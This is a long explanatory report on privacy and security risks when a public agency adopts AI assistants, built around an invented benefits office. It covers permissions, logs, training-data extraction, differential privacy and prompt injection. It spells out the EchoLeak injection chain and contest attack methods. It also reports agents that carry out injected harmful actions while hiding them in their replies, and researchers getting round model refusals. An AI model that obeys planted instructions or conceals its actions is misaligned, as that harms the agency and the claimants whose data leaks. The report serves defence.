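Suppose the invented benefits agency buys such an assistant for all 4,000 staff, separately from its claims assistant. Years ago, a manager in the fraud team had trouble giving a new colleague access to a folder called "Referrals", so she shared it with everyone in the organisation. She meant to undo this later but forgot. The folder is meant for 12 investigators, but all 4,000 staff can open it.

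For years this does no harm, because the folder sits six levels down in a part of the drive that caseworkers have no reason to visit. Then a caseworker asks the new assistant why a particular landlord's payments are late. The assistant searches every document she has the right to open, finds a referral in which a neighbour accuses the landlord of fraud, and summarises it, including the neighbour's name. She has broken no rule, and the access log shows a user opening a file she had permission to open, so the security team sees nothing unusual.

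The agency's folder was originally protected by being hard to find, though nobody had chosen that as a safeguard. The assistant made it easier to find without changing any permissions.

Such permissions can cover many people. *Almost all citizens of city of Eindhoven have their personal data exposed* (Dissent, 2024) reports that two files holding personal data on 221,511 Eindhoven residents were open to people without authorisation for a time in 2023. The municipality said the exposure was internal, but according to Bitdefender's article of the same title, it was unclear how many employees could open the files. No AI was involved, but with a search assistant running, any of those employees might have come across the contents by asking about a street.

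Before switching an assistant on, an agency can list every folder that is open to very large groups and ask each owner whether that access is right. With 2 million case files and years of forgotten sharing, this work is slow. Excluding sensitive folders from the assistant's search is quicker and makes them as hard to find as before, but leaves them open to the same people. The agency can also log in as an ordinary caseworker, ask the assistant for salaries, complaints and fraud referrals, and fix the permissions on anything it returns. These fixes would also limit the damage if outsiders managed to steer the assistant, as researchers did with Microsoft's Copilot in the EchoLeak attack.

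Besides permissions, an agency may rely on data loss prevention rules, which automatically limit what software may do with sensitive material. Microsoft's office software lets users label an email as confidential, and an organisation can set these rules to keep labelled emails away from the AI assistant. In early 2026 the rules stopped working for some customers, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised labelled emails in users' Sent and Drafts folders (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the discovery to 21 January, and Microsoft had deployed a fix by mid-February.

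Microsoft's warning about the fault appeared on a support dashboard for National Health Service staff in England, TahawulTech reported. The NHS said that any summaries would have stayed with the people who wrote the emails, and that the fault exposed no patient information.

Accounts of the harm differ. The OECD's incident database entry, *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), says the fault led to privacy breaches, but an AI system wrote that summary. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reports Microsoft's position that nobody gained access to information they weren't already allowed to see. This is plausible, because the folders belonged to the users. The fault still matters to an agency that uses labels to decide what an AI model may process. Its staff had labelled the emails correctly and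 its administrators had set the right rule, and neither could have known that the software was ignoring both. Material that must never reach the assistant is safer in a system that isn't connected to it.

### New copies in prompts, logs and indexes

An assistant that leaks nothing to the wrong person still creates more copies of the records it works with. Retrieval usually depends on a search index, which software builds by splitting each document into passages and converting each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The index stores these numbers, often with the passage itself. At the invented agency, an index of all 2 million case files would be close to a second copy of them. If staff delete a claimant's file or restrict who can see it, the old passages stay in the index until the software updates it, so the assistant may still quote a deleted file.

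Prompts accumulate faster. If half of the agency's staff each ask the claims assistant 10 questions a day, and each prompt carries five passages from case files, the log gains 100,000 passages a day. It would hold 3 million passages at any time if the agency kept full prompts for 30 working days, or 25 million if it kept them for a year of 250 working days. Chat histories, backups and the supplier's own records may hold further copies.

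The copies often have different readers from the originals. A developer who fixes faults in the assistant has no right to browse claimants' files but may need to read the log, where the same rent details and medical notes appear in plain text. Because the log is open to people who can't open the files, an intruder might also find it easier to reach than the file store.

*Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of privacy risks in AI systems. All 45 discussed human error and 37 discussed excessive access rights, but only 20 mentioned leaks through logs and 15 mentioned keeping data too long. These counts suggest that researchers pay less attention to logs and retention than to mistakes by staff, but they don't measure how often each problem occurs.

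An agency needs logs to investigate a wrong answer, help a claimant who appeals, or notice a caseworker looking up her neighbours. But it can log less text. The invented agency could record who asked, when, and which version of which document the assistant used, and leave the passage in the case file. An investigator with access to that file could then reconstruct the prompt, but the log alone wouldn't be enough for a developer without that access. Reconstruction works only if the agency keeps old versions of its documents. The agency could keep full prompts for a much shorter time, perhaps 30 days, to fix faults. Someone also has to check that deletion happens, because logs left behind by a retired system can expose sensitive data.

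### Do bans drive staff to shadow AI?

An agency can keep its data out of public chatbots by blocking them, supplying an approved one, or both. The usual argument against blocking is that staff who find the tools useful will get around the block, for example by photographing a letter with their own phone, which the agency can't monitor. *Your policy is why they went around you* (Heaton, 2026) makes this case from a consultancy's point of view, drawing on a September 2026 blog post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, warned that security teams "should not assume they are seeing the full picture".

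Most of the numbers in this debate come from surveys, several of them run by companies that sell related products. The British centre cited a finding that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. That figure comes from research by Microsoft, which sells an approved alternative. Salahuddin and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by UpGuard, a security company, in which over 80% of workers used unapproved tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

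Neither figure measures the effect of a ban. Where an employer has no AI policy, every tool is unapproved, so a high number may reflect slow management as much as defiance. The respondents were also workers in general, not civil servants, who may face stricter rules. *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* (Udinmwen, 2026) addresses bans more directly, reporting that 66% of office workers admitted to secretly using banned tools. TechRadar tags that story with the name of PagerDuty, a software company, which presumably commissioned the survey. If the figure is accurate, many people ignore bans, but it doesn't show that bans increase use, since even more people might have used the tools without one. Testing that would require comparing the same workforce before and after a ban, or similar agencies with and without one.

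The evidence that staff adopt approved tools is stronger than the evidence that they stop using unapproved ones. Use of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil has grown rapidly, for example, but it is unknown how many of its users gave up an unapproved tool.

Timing probably matters as much as the choice between blocking AI tools and supplying them. Salahuddin and colleagues point out that an employee can adopt a new tool in minutes, while an agency takes months or years to write and adopt a rule. They say British civil servants were already using chatbots widely when the Cabinet Office warned them in 2023 not to enter sensitive data. They also compared the texts of five widely used security and AI governance frameworks and found that none covers shadow AI in enough detail for a public body to act on. They have not yet tested their own scheme on real agencies.

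Privacy is disputed even with approved tools. In October 2026 Massachusetts officials said that residents' data was safe with the state's AI assistant, but advocates still had concerns (Smith, 2026, *State says resident data is safe with state AI tool*). An approved assistant used by thousands of people will also handle a far larger amount of sensitive text than a few employees would enter through secret accounts, and it brings the loose permissions and growing logs described above. On balance it is still the better choice, because the agency can search those logs, fix those permissions and hold the supplier to a contract. The agency can do none of this with a personal ChatGPT account, as the New South Wales authority found.

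An agency that supplies a good tool can also defend blocking the others more easily, as long as the block applies to everyone. DHS had both a block and an approved chatbot in 2025, and one of the officials complained that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT anyway. If a senior official needs a particular product, the agency can buy one account on the version that comes with a contract.

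## Can outsiders recover the data a model was trained on?

An agency that trains its own model on case files can expose those files even if it keeps staff from uploading them to public chatbots. Suppose a benefits agency fine-tunes a model on 100,000 past decision letters so that it drafts new ones in the agency's style. If a claimant's phone number follows her name in 20 of those letters, the model may store the number in its weights because doing so helps it predict the text. Anyone who later types the words that came before the number may get it back, even if they have no right to open her file.

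People call several different things "leaking training data":

| Term | Meaning | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The weights hold details of particular training records, not only general patterns | Nothing, since this is a property of the model |
| Training-data extraction | Getting the model to write out text from its training records | Access to the model, and usually some of the surrounding text |
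| Membership inference | Working out whether a given record was in the training data | The record or a close copy, and usually the model's probabilities |
| Model inversion | Reconstructing a record, or one missing detail, from the model's outputs | Many queries, and often other facts about the person |
| Recovery from a retrieval index | Turning the index's numbers back into text | A copy of the index |

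Researchers can measure memorisation without extracting any training data. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) gives one definition, which compares how well a model performs on a record when trained with it and when trained without it. Under this definition, a model may have memorised a letter that it never writes out, because training on the letter made the model much better at predicting its text.

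### How much a model stores

The early experiments used models trained on public text. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of word-for-word training passages, some rare and sensitive, from a model they could only query. Later researchers recovered more training text from larger models, and were more likely to recover passages that appeared more often in the training data, according to *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

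In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated how much data a model can store. They used small models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. They trained these models on strings of random tokens, the fragments in which a model reads text. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can only predict them by storing them. The amount stored grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

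At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters holds about 29 billion bits. Developers train such models on as many as 15 trillion tokens, which leaves 0.002 bits per token, so the model can't have stored most of its training text. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. If the invented agency's 100,000 letters average 500 words, the same capacity comes to 576 bits per word, far more than the model needs to store them all. This figure overstates the available capacity, because much of it is already in use and an agency often trains only a small set of added weights. But Morris and colleagues found that models with enough capacity memorised small datasets completely. With very large datasets, extraction worked no better on training text than on other text, so the remaining successes were good guesses.

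The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. Even at that rate, the model would have capacity for 128 bits per word of the agency's letters.

Commercial chatbots are designed to refuse requests for memorised text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and counted only long stretches that matched the original almost word for word. From the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% with Grok 3 and 4.0% with GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get round initial refusals from Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted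 books recovered 10% or less.

Companies have released newer models since, so these percentages don't apply to what an agency would buy today. Harry Potter is also a poor substitute for a case file, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. The experiment is better evidence that refusals don't reliably stop a model from revealing memorised text.

### Extraction from models fine-tuned on personal records

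Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran the test closest to the agency's situation in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set of 75,000 examples, repeating each address or number between 1 and 50 times. They then gave four fine-tuned models the text that came before each address or number and checked whether the models produced the address or number itself.

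Llama 3.2 1B leaked 16% of the details that appeared 5 times, 64% of those that appeared 10 times and 95% of those that appeared 20 times. Gemma 2 2B reached 88% by 10 repetitions, while Gemma 3 1B stayed near zero until 20 and then rose to 62% at 50. The fourth model, VaultGemma, came with a mathematical privacy guarantee that covers its original training data but not anything added later. It leaked 46% of the details that appeared 50 times.

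To check that repetition was the cause, the researchers took 50 of the details and retrained Gemma 2 with more copies of them each time. The extraction rate rose from zero with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten. A claimant's phone number could easily appear ten times in the letters of a long-running case.

A test on real hospital records gave a milder result. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German discharge summaries to write follow-up plans. Patients' names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans. Given the text before a name, the fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B almost never produced the right name. Given the first letter as well, it produced the right name 46 times on average over several training runs. The same model without fine-tuning, which had never seen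 the records, did so 25 times. Both found about 15 different names, so most of the fine-tuned model's additional correct answers were repeats. In an 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning lowered the count from 83 to 48.

Without the untuned model for comparison, all 46 hits would have looked like leaks. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) makes the related point that capable models copy text from a prompt at nearly the same rate whether or not they trained on it. An agency that tests its own model needs such a control.

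The two experiments also gave different results on repetition. In the hospital data, how often a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it. The most likely reason for the difference is that Noor and colleagues trained their models to fill in the same details they later asked for, whereas the hospital models never had to write a name. The invented agency's letter-drafting model is closer to Noor's models, because it learns to write names and contact details. Both teams used small models and assumed the attacker already had the surrounding text. An outsider rarely has that text, but a claimant's former partner or landlord might.

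### Was this person in the data?

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, but sometimes membership alone is sensitive. If the agency trained a model only on fraud referrals, anyone who learned that a neighbour's record was in the training data would also learn that someone had reported him.

The attack relies on a model giving a higher probability to text it was trained on. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on web text to run one of the strongest known versions. They scored it by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data, so random guessing would score 0.5. Under normal training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7. When they trained a model for ten passes over its data, the score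 rose from 0.57 to 0.80.

Fine-tuning usually involves several passes over a small dataset, which helps the attacker. Using a different attack, Noor and colleagues report scores above 0.96 for several fine-tuned models, but scores of 0.51 to 0.74 in their more controlled comparison. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the attack Hayes and colleagues used loses much of its apparent advantage when developers take standard steps against overfitting, where a model learns its examples too closely.

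Success at identifying training data is a poor guide to success at extracting it. Of the 1,000 records that Hayes and colleagues' attack ranked as most likely to be training data, 713 were. The researchers couldn't extract any of them in practice, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the trained model. For any two datasets that differ in a single record, and any set of possible trained models, the chance that training on one dataset produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the chance with the other dataset, plus δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

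The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let the set be all the models that would make an attacker answer "yes, she was in the data". If she was, the chance of a "yes" is the attacker's true-positive rate. If she wasn't, it is the false-positive rate. So, as *That which we call private* (2019) states it:

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Suppose the attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ is small enough to ignore:

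| ε | e^ε | Most members the attacker can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 14.8% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No limit, since the formula gives 298% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who tested a million people, 1,000 of whom were in the data, would correctly identify about three of those 1,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. At ε = 8, the formula provides no guarantee.

The training method may still protect people at ε = 8, because the formula assumes the least protective method that fits a given ε and δ. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Based on ε and δ alone, an attacker could detect up to 99.95% of members at a false-positive rate of 10%, but a full analysis of the same training run put the limit at 61%. An agency should therefore ask a supplier for the full analysis.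 It can also consult NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

The agency also needs to check what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers one letter and a claimant has 30 letters, her protection is much weaker than the quoted ε suggests. The agency would need a guarantee that treats everything about one person as a single record.

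#### What it costs

The usual method caps how far any one example can move the weights and then adds random noise. In Noor and colleagues' experiment, this training at ε = 5 stopped every extraction, with no successes in 9,600 attempts. The attacks also failed at ε = 8. For details that appeared 50 times, the formal guarantee was too weak to promise this, so the result is evidence about those particular attacks. Accuracy fell on both of the ordinary tasks they measured, sorting news stories by topic and judging whether one sentence follows from another:

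| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence pairs, ordinary training | Sentence pairs, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 78% | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90% | 83% | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 90% | 75% | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 89% | 48% | 54% | 32% |

The sentence task has three possible answers, so VaultGemma did no better than guessing. These losses may be larger than necessary, because the researchers kept the other training settings the same for a fair comparison, and private training often needs different ones. On the hospital records, Szep and colleagues' score for the follow-up plans dropped only from 0.72 to 0.70. In a benefits office, a model would probably lose the most accuracy on unusual claims, since the method is designed to limit what a model can learn from a handful of records.

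Differential privacy limits extraction only when the secret is hard enough to guess beforehand, as Che (2026) proves in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*. A common surname with a known first letter may be too easy to guess, while a random ten-digit number is not. In Szep and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model, differentially private training left the number of correct names almost unchanged, at 50 against 48. Training the model to prefer text with the names masked cut the number to 3, but that method has no mathematical guarantee. Che also describes a model that passed the audits practitioners normally use, yet reproduced a secret word for word in response to one prompt.

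### Inversion and retrieval indexes

In a model inversion attack on a scoring model, an attacker might know most of a claimant's details but not whether she has a disability. He submits her details with each possible answer and picks the one that makes the model most confident. He may be right because the model memorised her record, or only because most people with her other details have the same answer, which he might have learned from published statistics. NCSC-IE recommends less precise outputs, query limits and logs of unusual queries to make such attacks harder. For example, an agency could return "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a score with four decimal places.

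A retrieval index stores passages as numbers, but converting them doesn't encrypt them. A thief with a copy of the index and the same conversion software can guess a passage, convert the guess, and keep adjusting it until the numbers match. Short passages, such as a name and a diagnosis, should be the easiest to recover. If the index also keeps the original text, the thief can read it. The index therefore needs the same protection as the case files.

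### Fine-tune on the records or look them up?

An agency that wants a model to use its records can train the model on them, or leave them where they are and retrieve them when a user asks a question.

| | Fine-tuning on records | Retrieval with access checks |
|---|---|---|
| Where the records are | Partly in the weights, as well as the original files | In the files, the index and the logs |
| Who might see them | Anyone who can query the model | Users with rights to the file, if the checks work |
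| What a thief would want | The weights | The index, the logs or the service-account key |
| What each question sends to a cloud model | The question | The question and the retrieved passages |
| Removing one person's data | Difficult without retraining | Delete the file and update the index |

Retrieving facts about individuals from files is safer than training a model on them, mainly because software can check a user's rights to a file but not to part of a model's weights. The software has to check those rights before it adds a passage to the prompt, since a model can't be relied on to withhold text in its prompt. If the model runs in a commercial cloud, however, retrieval sends real case details there with every question. Loose permissions or a service account with too much access can also defeat the checks.

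Fine-tuning makes more sense for style and format. The invented agency could replace names, numbers and addresses in its letters with made-up ones before training, though an unusual set of circumstances might still identify someone. Lu and colleagues describe governments licensing a commercial model and fine-tuning it in their own secure environment. This keeps the records from the supplier, but the model's users could still recover them. If the agency has to train on real records, the simplest rule is to give the model only to staff who could lawfully read all those records.

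### Has this happened to a government?

There appears to be no public case of an outsider extracting training data from a government's model. NCSC-IE's real case studies don't include one from any kind of organisation. The known government leaks happened in more ordinary ways, such as a contractor in New South Wales uploading a spreadsheet to ChatGPT. Yet of the 45 studies that Billiris and colleagues reviewed, 42 discussed memorisation and 40 discussed membership inference, far more than discussed leaks through logs.

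The lack of cases is some evidence that attackers have easier ways to get records. It is weak evidence that government models are safe, because a successful extraction would be hard to notice. The attacker sends ordinary-looking questions and reads the answers, without stealing a file or breaking a password. Someone who read the log would still have to recognise that a phone number in one answer belonged to a real claimant. An agency can check for extraction by planting invented names and numbers in its fine-tuning data and trying to extract them before launch. Once the model is in use, the agency can search its answers for the planted details.

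## How can a document or email turn an AI assistant against its owner?

A dishonest landlord can attack the invented benefits agency's claims assistant by writing a letter. He doesn't need an account, and he doesn't have to question the model, as he would to extract training data. Staff scan the letter into a claimant's file, and weeks later the assistant's software retrieves a passage from it to answer a caseworker's question. If that passage makes the model follow the landlord's instructions, he has carried out a prompt injection.

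In a direct prompt injection, the person using the assistant types the hostile text, as a caseworker might to get around the agency's standing instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking, an attacker plants the text in material that the model reads while working for someone else. Indirect injection is the bigger worry for a benefits office, because anyone can write to the office and the caseworker who triggers the attack has done nothing wrong. It has also been harder to prevent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded in OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 Sol model, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones.

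### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

The model receives the landlord's letter in the same stretch of text as the agency's standing instructions. The software can put markers around the letter, and the supplier can train the model to give more weight to the agency's instructions. But the markers are also text, and nothing in the model blocks the letter from influencing the reply. The letter has to influence the reply because the assistant needs it to say whether the claimant had paid her rent.

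Older software had a similar problem, called SQL injection. Many websites store their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. If a program pastes a visitor's text directly into such a command, the visitor can type in commands that the database will run. Programmers solved this by sending the command first, with a blank for the visitor's text, and sending the text separately. The database then treats the text as a value, whatever it contains.

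David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argues that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. He is a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which published the post in December 2025. A database handles commands and values differently, so a programmer can keep them separate. A model only predicts the next token, so filters, markers and training all try to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that an attacker can trick into using rights the attacker does not have. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and sees a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection.

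The argument is convincing that a model with no internal boundary can't be guaranteed to resist hostile messages. It is weaker evidence of how often attacks succeed, because such a model could still ignore nearly all of them. Attack success rates have fallen a long way since he wrote.

### EchoLeak

The best-known indirect injection against an office assistant is EchoLeak, which the security researchers at Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. In outline, it worked like this:

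1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. The wording got past the filter that Microsoft used to catch injection attempts.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot's retrieval picked up the email as relevant and put it in the prompt alongside internal material.
3. The model followed the instructions and wrote confidential details from the prompt into a web address in its reply.
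4. Microsoft's software was supposed to remove outside links from replies, but the attacker had formatted this one so that it survived. When the employee's software requested the address, the details went to the attacker.

*EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes the attack as a zero-click chain of bypasses that began with a single email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, writes instead that in the last step the data left when somebody clicked a link. "Zero-click" is the better description because the link's address could belong to an image, which software loads automatically.

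Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Information Security Buzz gives the same month). The public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. But for about four months, they were exposed to a flaw they didn't know about and couldn't have repaired themselves.

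There is no evidence that criminals or spies used EchoLeak, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Microsoft says attackers did not reach sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is best placed to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. EchoLeak was therefore a working attack on a product that public bodies use, but not a known breach of any of them.

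### Three conditions for a leak

Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues that this kind of data theft needs three things at once, which he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one would have stopped the theft, even if the model still followed the email's instructions.

The hypothetical claims assistant has access to private data, but how much the model can reach depends on whether ordinary software or the model itself chooses the files. The assistant's service account can open all 2 million case files. In the plain version, ordinary software selects the claimant's file before the model receives any input, and the model can't retrieve another. The landlord's letter could then expose only what is in the same prompt, such as the claimant's medical notes. If a developer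 later let the model run its own searches, the same letter could expose every file.

It is also exposed to untrusted text, and the agency can't change that, because reading outsiders' letters is the assistant's job.

Whether the assistant can send data out depends on how it displays replies. If the caseworker's screen shows plain text, the reply goes to her and the log, and the landlord gets nothing unless she copies it into a letter to him. If the screen shows formatted text with images, her browser may contact an outside address as soon as the reply appears, as in EchoLeak. An agent that can send letters or emails is already built to send data out. A developer might add images or email in an afternoon to make the assistant more useful, without realising that this adds the last condition the attack needs.

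The general office assistant that the same agency bought for all 4,000 staff is more exposed. It searches each user's email as well as the shared folders, so a single prompt could contain both an outsider's message and material from the fraud team's badly protected "Referrals" folder.

The conditions apply only to leaks. A hostile letter could also make the claims assistant report a proof of rent that doesn't exist, even if the assistant has no way to send data out.

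### How often do attacks succeed?

Much of the evidence comes from Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in which people win prizes for attacking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every agent failed repeatedly in every category of task. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. When attackers tried to make an agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. Because a session could contain many attempts, these rates are much higher than the overall success rate per attempt, which was about 3.4%.

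A later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), tested only indirect injection. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. A payment to the wrong account harms an agency whether or not the reply mentions it, so the 16% is arguably the more relevant number.

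Unlike the landlord, contestants could read the conversation they were attacking, knew exactly which action to trigger, and could retry as often as they liked. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks of this type.

However, an attacker may not need to know much about the target. Attacks that succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which made the agent treat its work as a simulation, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The landlord could refine his letter by testing it on a model he rents before sending it.

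#### Models from 2026

Gray Swan has kept running contests, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It has also turned the strongest attacks into a standard test. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, alongside results from PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which plants attacks in long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it has a commercial interest in high numbers.

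| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | — |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | — | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | — | 91.4% |

The Gray Swan figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). They are only roughly comparable, because the two sets of attacks differ slightly and the companies had different safeguards switched on. PromptArmor's margins of error are about 4 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models, too wide to rank them. But GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced, on both tests. Results also vary very widely between suppliers, so an agency's choice of model matters.

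A supplier's own test results can look much better than an outsider's. OpenAI reports that only 0.21% of indirect attacks from its automated attacker succeeded against GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in fifteen independent attempts would be about 3%, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's test. One likely reason is that OpenAI also uses its automated attacker to train the model.

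Testing against a fixed list of attacks can also mislead. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker for Anthropic on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. When Claude Fable 5.1 ran without special filters, 57% of the attempts succeeded, including at least one in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers this test far easier for the attacker than real conditions, since a real attacker couldn't practise on the target.

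Every successful attack in that test hit a request that Anthropic's cyber security safeguards had rerouted from Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An agency that buys one model may therefore get some answers from another, so it needs to test the service as its staff will use it.

### How small rates add up

Suppose that each hostile document has a 0.5% chance of working, which was the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 in the 2026 paper. The chance that one document fails is 0.995, and the chance that 200 all fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, about 37%. So the chance that at least one works is:

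1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

The hypothetical agency receives 2.5 million documents a year, so 200 hostile ones would be one in 12,500. If a better model reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% per hostile document, the chance of at least one success across those 200 would be 18%.

This calculation assumes independence, meaning that every document has the same chance and one result doesn't change the odds for the next. Published results for repeated attempts can be used to check this assumption. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures in the table come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and are for stronger attacks than the contest average. The Claude Opus 4.6 figures, reported by VentureBeat, are for agents that operate a screen and have no extra safeguards.

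| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is close for a few attempts but much too high for many, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others very hard. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and most further attempts are wasted on the rest. If the agency's 200 hostile documents were copies of one letter, they might nearly all fail or nearly all work, so the 63% is probably too high for documents of fixed quality. It could be too low if the attacker learns from each failure, for example by seeing which claims the agency pays.

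### What each defence guarantees

An agency can try to make the model follow fewer hostile instructions, or it can design the system so that following them does less harm. Only the second approach can guarantee protection, and only against particular routes of attack.

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Filter incoming text for attacks | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed | False alarms on genuine letters |
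| Train the model to ignore instructions in documents | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed | Little for the agency, since the supplier does it |
| Mark which text came from outside | Nothing, though fewer attacks succeed | Almost nothing |
| Show replies as plain text | A reply can't load an outside address by itself | No images or clickable links |
| Remove tools while the model reads outside text | The text can't trigger those tools | The assistant can't act on what it reads |
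| Let only fixed fields out of the reading step | The text can change those fields and nothing else | No answers to unforeseen questions |

The guarantees hold only if ordinary software enforces them. A standing instruction telling the model not to use a tool does not guarantee that the model won't use it.

#### Lowering the rate

Filters that inspect incoming text can help a great deal. In Anthropic's test with the trained attacker, they cut the success rate per attempt from 57% to 13%. But the attacker still got through in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the filters, because 200 attempts were enough to find a gap. Safeguards worked better against less tailored attacks. In 110 web-browsing scenarios with 10 attempts at each, 2.6% of attacks on Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards, and none did when Anthropic combined its filters with a second check on the agent's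 actions. Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, so they did not adapt to the safeguards.

The weakest filters search for known phrases, but David C points out that an instruction can be reworded in endless ways. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues also cite work in which attackers adapted to defences and broke through several for which no successful attacks had previously been reported.

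#### Removing a route

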